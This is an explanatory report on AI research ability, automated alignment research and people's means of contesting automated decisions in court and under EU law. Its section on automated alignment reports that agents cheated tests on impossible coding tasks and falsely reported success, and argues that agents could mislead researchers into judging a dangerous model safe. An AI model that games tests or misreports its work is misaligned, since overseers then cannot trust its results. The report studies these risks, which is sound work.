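The human lead is partly a result of how the researchers built the test. Before discussion, they agreed only 53% of the time, and the test excludes most of the cases that divided them. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so a model that recognised a good idea most researchers disliked would lose marks. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the researchers also posted *TASTE*, doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

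*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals, which six AI models wrote based on literature up to 2025, with papers from 2026. The models chose many of the same topics as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts judged proposals and papers without knowing their origin, the AI proposals were furthest behind in expected success and closest in presentation. A reviewer who relied on presentation would therefore miss much of the difference. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the human ideas had already led to finished papers, while weaker ones had probably been dropped.

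Models do much better when they have a fixed problem and a score to improve. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. In a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception and flattery. Their best methods significantly reduced these failures, and the improvement carried over to a test the researchers had held back. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop their own methods.

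These results are consistent with AI being faster and better at recalling facts, while people are still better at judging which ideas deserve attention. An agent that can score its attempts can try many ideas and keep whatever works, even if its first choices are poor, but someone choosing between proposals has no scores yet. The evidence that people judge ideas better is weaker than the evidence for AI's advantages, because it depends on human opinions about what makes a good idea. A fairer test would be to carry out a random selection of proposals, including some that people rejected, and compare the results with the predictions made by people and by AI.

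### When there is no clear test of success

AI companies may use agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that these agents could convince researchers that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, since people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Others are hard because people systematically misjudge them. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether.

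Researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster just to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much they can learn from it. If people misjudge this evidence, training a model on their approval favours errors that reviewers will probably miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent setting up a test might name a file "scheming_test", which would show the model that it is being tested.

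Even research without errors can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Agents that share training data and methods make hidden shared assumptions more likely, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to compare.

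In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such mistakes, as it did with the aether. The paper argues that alignment researchers may discover theirs too late, after a company has released a dangerous model. It acknowledges that people still disagree about how likely such a disaster is.

The paper cites company reports on impossible coding tasks as evidence that agents already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. The paper predicts that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research, but the failures it cites were caught, and it doesn't directly compare the two kinds of research.

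One possible solution is to train agents on easier tasks and hope their skill carries over, but confirming this requires someone who can judge the harder tasks. Another is to break the question into parts, but current oversight methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. The paper also proposes an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team searches for them with an agent's help. This would measure how many errors reviewers miss, though only for the kinds of errors the first team thought to hide.

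## Legal cases: contesting a decision without the expertise behind it

Reviewers of code and research usually work for the organisation that uses the AI system, so they can ask questions and look at the system's output. Someone whose bank has refused her a loan has no such access, and she may know nothing about statistics. But to contest the decision, she has to show that it was wrong or improperly made, and she can often do that without knowing how the system works.

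### Five things to attack

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of €10,000. A credit model puts her risk of default at 12%, and the bank refuses because its limit is 8%. She could attack the refusal in five ways:

| Target | What she might argue | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The model counted a debt that belongs to someone with the same name | Her own records |
| Rule | The 8% limit is for unsecured loans, and she offered her car as security | The bank's lending rules |
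| Procedure | The bank gave her no chance to respond, though the law required it to | The legal requirements |
| Authority | A loan officer had to make the decision, but only forwarded the model's result | A record of who decided |
| Outcome | An independent adviser has studied her finances and thinks she can repay | An expert who does not depend on the bank |

If she finds a mistake in the data or the rule, she may be able to show that the bank would have approved the loan under its own policy. Challenges to the procedure or the authority can succeed even if the refusal was right, but they may only get her a new decision with the same result.

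The refusal is much harder for her to contest if the model itself is wrong. Perhaps it overestimates the risk for people who have recently moved from abroad, as she has. Nothing in her file would show this. Repaying a loan from another lender would not prove the model wrong either, because 88 of every 100 people with a 12% risk repay. The bank doesn't learn from its mistake, since it never finds out whether the people it refuses would have repaid. An independent opinion on the outcome could help her, but it is the only one of the five challenges that requires someone with expertise in judging credit risk.

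### The Houston teachers

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district in Texas rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. The system compared the test score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference could vary by chance, and sorted teachers into five categories by the result. For example, if a class's growth was 3 points below the average and the standard error was 1.5, the result was −2. Teachers with results below −2 were placed in the bottom category.

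Student performance at first made up half of a teacher's overall rating, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. SAS treated its method as a trade secret and would not reveal it to the teachers or even to the district.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The district admitted that it did not check the scores itself and that teachers could not recompute them. An expert working for the teachers could not recompute them either, despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would get. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score alone, because it would have to pay for a new analysis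 of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed for using drugs. An appeals court held that the controllers were denied due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution guarantees, because their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested. If the samples had still existed, another laboratory could have repeated the test without the controllers needing to understand the chemistry. The teachers had no such option because nobody outside SAS could repeat the calculation.

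The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle the teachers to SAS's secrets. The court agreed, but said the remedy in such a case was to overturn the district's policy and keep the secrets confidential.

This victory was limited, because the court only let the claim about procedure go to trial and rejected all the teachers' other claims. The court also defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method. Education Week (2017) reported that the system put some teachers at risk of lower scores, including those whose students were still learning English. But the court held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", so the teachers could insist on a way to check the calculation but not on a better measure of good teaching.

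The case never went to trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to a union press release that Ravitch (2017) republished. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

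### State v. Loomis

In a criminal case a year before the Houston ruling, another court accepted a score calculated by a secret method. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the rating among his reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, did not disclose how the program weighed different factors.

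In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check whether his COMPAS score was accurate. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the COMPAS report, including one that gave his number of previous arrests as 12, and could argue that other information showed the score to be wrong. He still could not challenge how the score was calculated.

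The court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that include a score must warn judges that the method is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups, not individuals, and that nobody has validated the program for Wisconsin's population. They must also mention studies that question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

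The two courts differed mainly in how much they thought the score mattered. The Houston court did not believe a hearing officer would freely disregard a score the district used to identify ineffective teachers. In Wisconsin, the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the state Supreme Court accepted this. Loomis could also check the facts about himself, while a teacher's score depended on the test results of students across the state, most of which she could not see.

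The judge's assurance is hard to test, because someone who has seen a high score cannot easily know what he would have decided without it. The judge did not need the score unless it affected his decision, and in that case Loomis had good reason to ask how Northpointe had calculated it. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process.

Warnings are also a weak safeguard. They did not prevent overreliance in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, and a judge who reads that a score may be wrong still does not know how much to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding" of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The lawyers could answer few of the court's questions about how the program worked, and the court had turned down Northpointe's offer to submit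 a brief, despite her objection.

### The right to contest in EU law

European law gives people a more explicit right to challenge automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations to make a decision about someone "solely" by automated means if it has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

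The word "solely" creates a possible loophole, because an organisation could have an employee approve every automated decision and then argue that Article 22 does not apply. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who knows too little to judge the system's output arguably fails this test, in which case the person affected keeps her rights under Article 22.

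A similar loophole arose in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. It argued that the banks made the actual decisions. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

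If the CJEU had ruled otherwise, a rejected applicant might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had made no decision, and the bank generally could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court did not specify exactly how strongly a lender must rely on a score, so a bank that departs from the score in one case out of five could still dispute whether the ruling applies.

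### What the company has to explain

The next question was how much a credit agency has to reveal. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the agency had assessed her, it sent her information that suggested her credit was very good, and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". None of this explained why she had been refused the contract.

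A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information CK would need. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of other scores from the six months before and after CK's own, so that she could check that the information was true.

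In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Austrian court could, however, find it sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

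Such information can help someone contest a decision as well as improve their next application. If the agency told CK that she would have passed had she lived in another part of Vienna, she could argue, without knowing the formula, that her address is a poor reason to doubt that she can pay €10 a month. She can also use her general right of access to check the data about herself. But she could not learn from either whether the agency has described its method truthfully, which is why the expert wanted the list of other people's scores.

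The CJEU left that problem to courts and data protection authorities. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

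This gives a person in CK's position an independent body that can examine the secret method on her behalf, which the Houston teachers lacked. This only works if that body understands the method. The Viennese court needed an expert to decide what to ask for, and credit scores are much simpler than the large AI models companies might use for such decisions in future.

### Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act

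The EU's AI Act adds duties on human oversight of high-risk systems and a new right for the people those systems affect. Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, override it and stop it. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

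Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human was genuinely involved in making. But it only entitles her to an explanation, so she needs another law to get the decision changed.

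The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed many of them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in the areas that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit and employment. The date for systems built into products is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

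These dates apply to Article 14. It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies, because that article is in a separate chapter that was also due to apply from 2 August 2026. If the postponement covers only the requirements for high-risk systems, as Leaseurope's description suggests, the right may already apply. But it would be difficult to use before December 2027, because it depends on the system being classed as high-risk, and the legal framework for such systems does not apply yet.

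### Can overseers do what Article 14 asks?

The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In 2022 he concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. He proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must show evidence that its proposed oversight works.

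Johann Laux of the University of Oxford says on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface* that an organisation can give an overseer two pages about bias and errors and then simply record that it has instructed her. It would have to test her afterwards to learn whether the instructions work, which is slow and expensive. Laux also says that people tend to trust a system more if they hear that a human is involved, and that this trust is misplaced if the human cannot oversee it effectively. When something goes wrong, the overseer may be blamed for a mistake she had no real chance of preventing.

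One reply is that Article 14 requires overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, not to match its expertise. A hospital's clinical lead can suspend a faulty scan-reading tool without being able to read a scan herself. Understanding the tool's limitations helps her with known weaknesses, but it may not let her recognise a new kind of error.

Another reply is to divide the work of oversight, and Gaube and colleagues describe three layers. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. In the first layer, people check and correct individual outputs as they appear. In the second, developers and others look for patterns over weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In the third, compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible and that overseers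 can introduce errors and biases.

They also distinguish goals by how ambitious they are. The least demanding is for a person to take over when a system fails or reaches its limits. Detecting errors in the system's output is harder, and getting people and the system to do better together than either would alone is harder still. A bank could therefore meet a modest goal with staff who could not meet a more ambitious one, provided it was honest about which goal it had chosen.

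Dividing the work is a good answer to part of the criticism. An analyst who compares refusals across thousands of applicants may discover that a model is unfair to recent immigrants, which no loan officer could see in one file. But correcting the model protects only future applicants, so the woman in the loan example will still be without her loan unless someone also reopens old cases.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes gave more time without solving this problem. The extra time could be useful for testing oversight. When the delay was still a proposal, Laux said that technical standards for human oversight were missing, and that the international standards body ISO was far from finishing the one it was writing.

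### What appeals reveal about errors

KFF, a health policy research organisation, has published figures on how often people in the United States use their right to appeal health insurance decisions. One set covers plans sold through the government website HealthCare.gov. The other covers requests for approval before treatment under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover mostly older people at public expense.

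| Denials in 2023 | Share appealed | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, claims | Less than 1% | 44% |
| Medicare Advantage, requests for approval | 11.7% | 81.7%, fully or partly |

KFF's figures do not separate denials that involved AI from the rest. A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth concerned an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The families who sued alleged that it had an error rate of 90%, because more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned. They also said only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth said it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

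Even if those figures are right, they do not show that 90% of all denials were wrong. Let *s* be the share of denials that people appeal and *w* the share of appeals that succeed. If every appeal reaches the right result, the share of all denials that are wrong lies between

*sw* and 1 − *s*(1 − *w*).

With the lawsuit's figures, that is anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. For Medicare Advantage, the range is 9.6% to 97.9%, still far too wide to be useful. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but illness, lack of time or not knowing that they can appeal may stop others whose cases are just as strong.

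A random sample is a much better guide. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on 250 requests for approval that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied during one week in June 2019. Expert reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

This is far below the success rate of appeals. Suppose 13% of denials were wrong in 2023 too, or 130 of every 1,000. Patients would appeal 117 of the 1,000 and win about 96 times. If they won only when the denial was wrong, about 74% of wrongly denied patients must have appealed, compared with 2.4% of the others. Patients and their doctors are probably not that good at spotting mistakes. More likely, many appeals succeed because a doctor sends in documents that were missing from the original request, or because the share of wrong denials had risen since 2019.

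The inspector general's report also gives common reasons for the wrong denials. Some insurers had applied clinical criteria that were not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. A patient could contest such a denial by comparing the stated reason with Medicare's rules. Other insurers had said that documents were missing when the file already contained enough evidence, and a patient could contest that by pointing to the documents. In neither case would she have to show that she knew more medicine than the insurer.

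### Does a way to appeal improve decisions?

Experiments on the design of appeals have mostly measured whether people consider a process fair. In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about fictional loan decisions made by an algorithm. Participants considered the procedure fairer when applicants could contest the decision. Explanations made participants feel better informed, but the researchers found no evidence that having a person oversee the algorithm affected how fair participants considered it.

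Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people in 2022 how they would want someone to review an algorithm's decision about them. The participants preferred a quick review by a person, with a chance to take part. They said this was the fairest kind of review, partly because it offered the best chance of a favourable result.

In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several kinds of appeal against automated decisions to remove content from social media. None made participants see the decisions as fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal did. Many participants used their appeal to object to the platform's rules or to automation itself, which a review of one decision would not change.

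People can also feel that a process is fair when their objections have no effect. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set students a work target. Students who could comment only after the target was final still considered the procedure fairer than did students who could not comment at all. Those who could comment beforehand considered it fairest. A company could therefore raise customer satisfaction by adding an appeal form that nobody reads, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether appeals correct mistakes.

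There is much less evidence on whether a second look makes decisions more accurate. The best comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where people rather than algorithms decide claims for benefits. For nearly 15 years, the board sent a random 5% of judges' draft decisions to a team of lawyers, who told the judge about any legal errors before the board issued the decision. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues compared the reviewed decisions with the board's other decisions, across almost 600,000 cases. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court overturned the decision.

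Ho and colleagues trace this failure to the fact that the board also reported the review results as a measure of its own accuracy, so it looked better when reviewers found fewer errors. The reviewers were qualified lawyers, which suggests that expertise is not enough if the organisation benefits when its reviewers find no errors. The veterans also took no part in the reviews, whereas someone who appeals can supply facts that the first decision left out.

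### A second look from someone who knows less

A reviewer often doesn't need to match the system's knowledge. If the woman in the loan example shows that a debt is not hers, a bank employee can delete it and run the model again. If her estimated risk falls from 12% to 6%, she gets the loan, although neither she nor the employee knows how the model works. The employee can also check which limit applied and who made the decision.

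Judging the outcome is harder. Suppose an insurer's AI system has denied 100 requests for treatment, 13 of them wrongly, and a reviewer gets 70% of cases right whether or not the denial was correct. If she reviewed all 100, she would reverse about nine wrong denials and 26 correct ones, so only about a quarter of her reversals would be justified. Now suppose she reviews 100 appealed denials, half of them wrong because patients mostly appeal when they have a strong case. She would reverse 35 wrong denials and 15 correct ones, so 70% of her reversals would be justified. This selection makes appeals a misleading guide to the overall error rate, but it also makes a reviewer with limited knowledge more useful.

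An insurer that wants a real second look should give the reviewer the patient's file and the new evidence before showing her the system's conclusion, so that she makes up her own mind. She also needs the authority to reverse the decision and enough time to read the file.

US law often allows patients to take disputes about medical judgment to an independent reviewer whose decision binds the insurer. This gives the patient access to expertise she lacks and removes the insurer's influence over the result. It works less well if the AI system is more accurate than the independent doctor, because the doctor is then more likely than the system to be wrong when they disagree.

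The law can still decide who bears the risk of that uncertainty. For example, it could require the insurer to pay for a treatment unless an independent doctor accepts its reasons for refusing. Insurers would then pay for some treatments that the system was right to refuse, but patients would no longer be denied care for reasons that nobody could explain.
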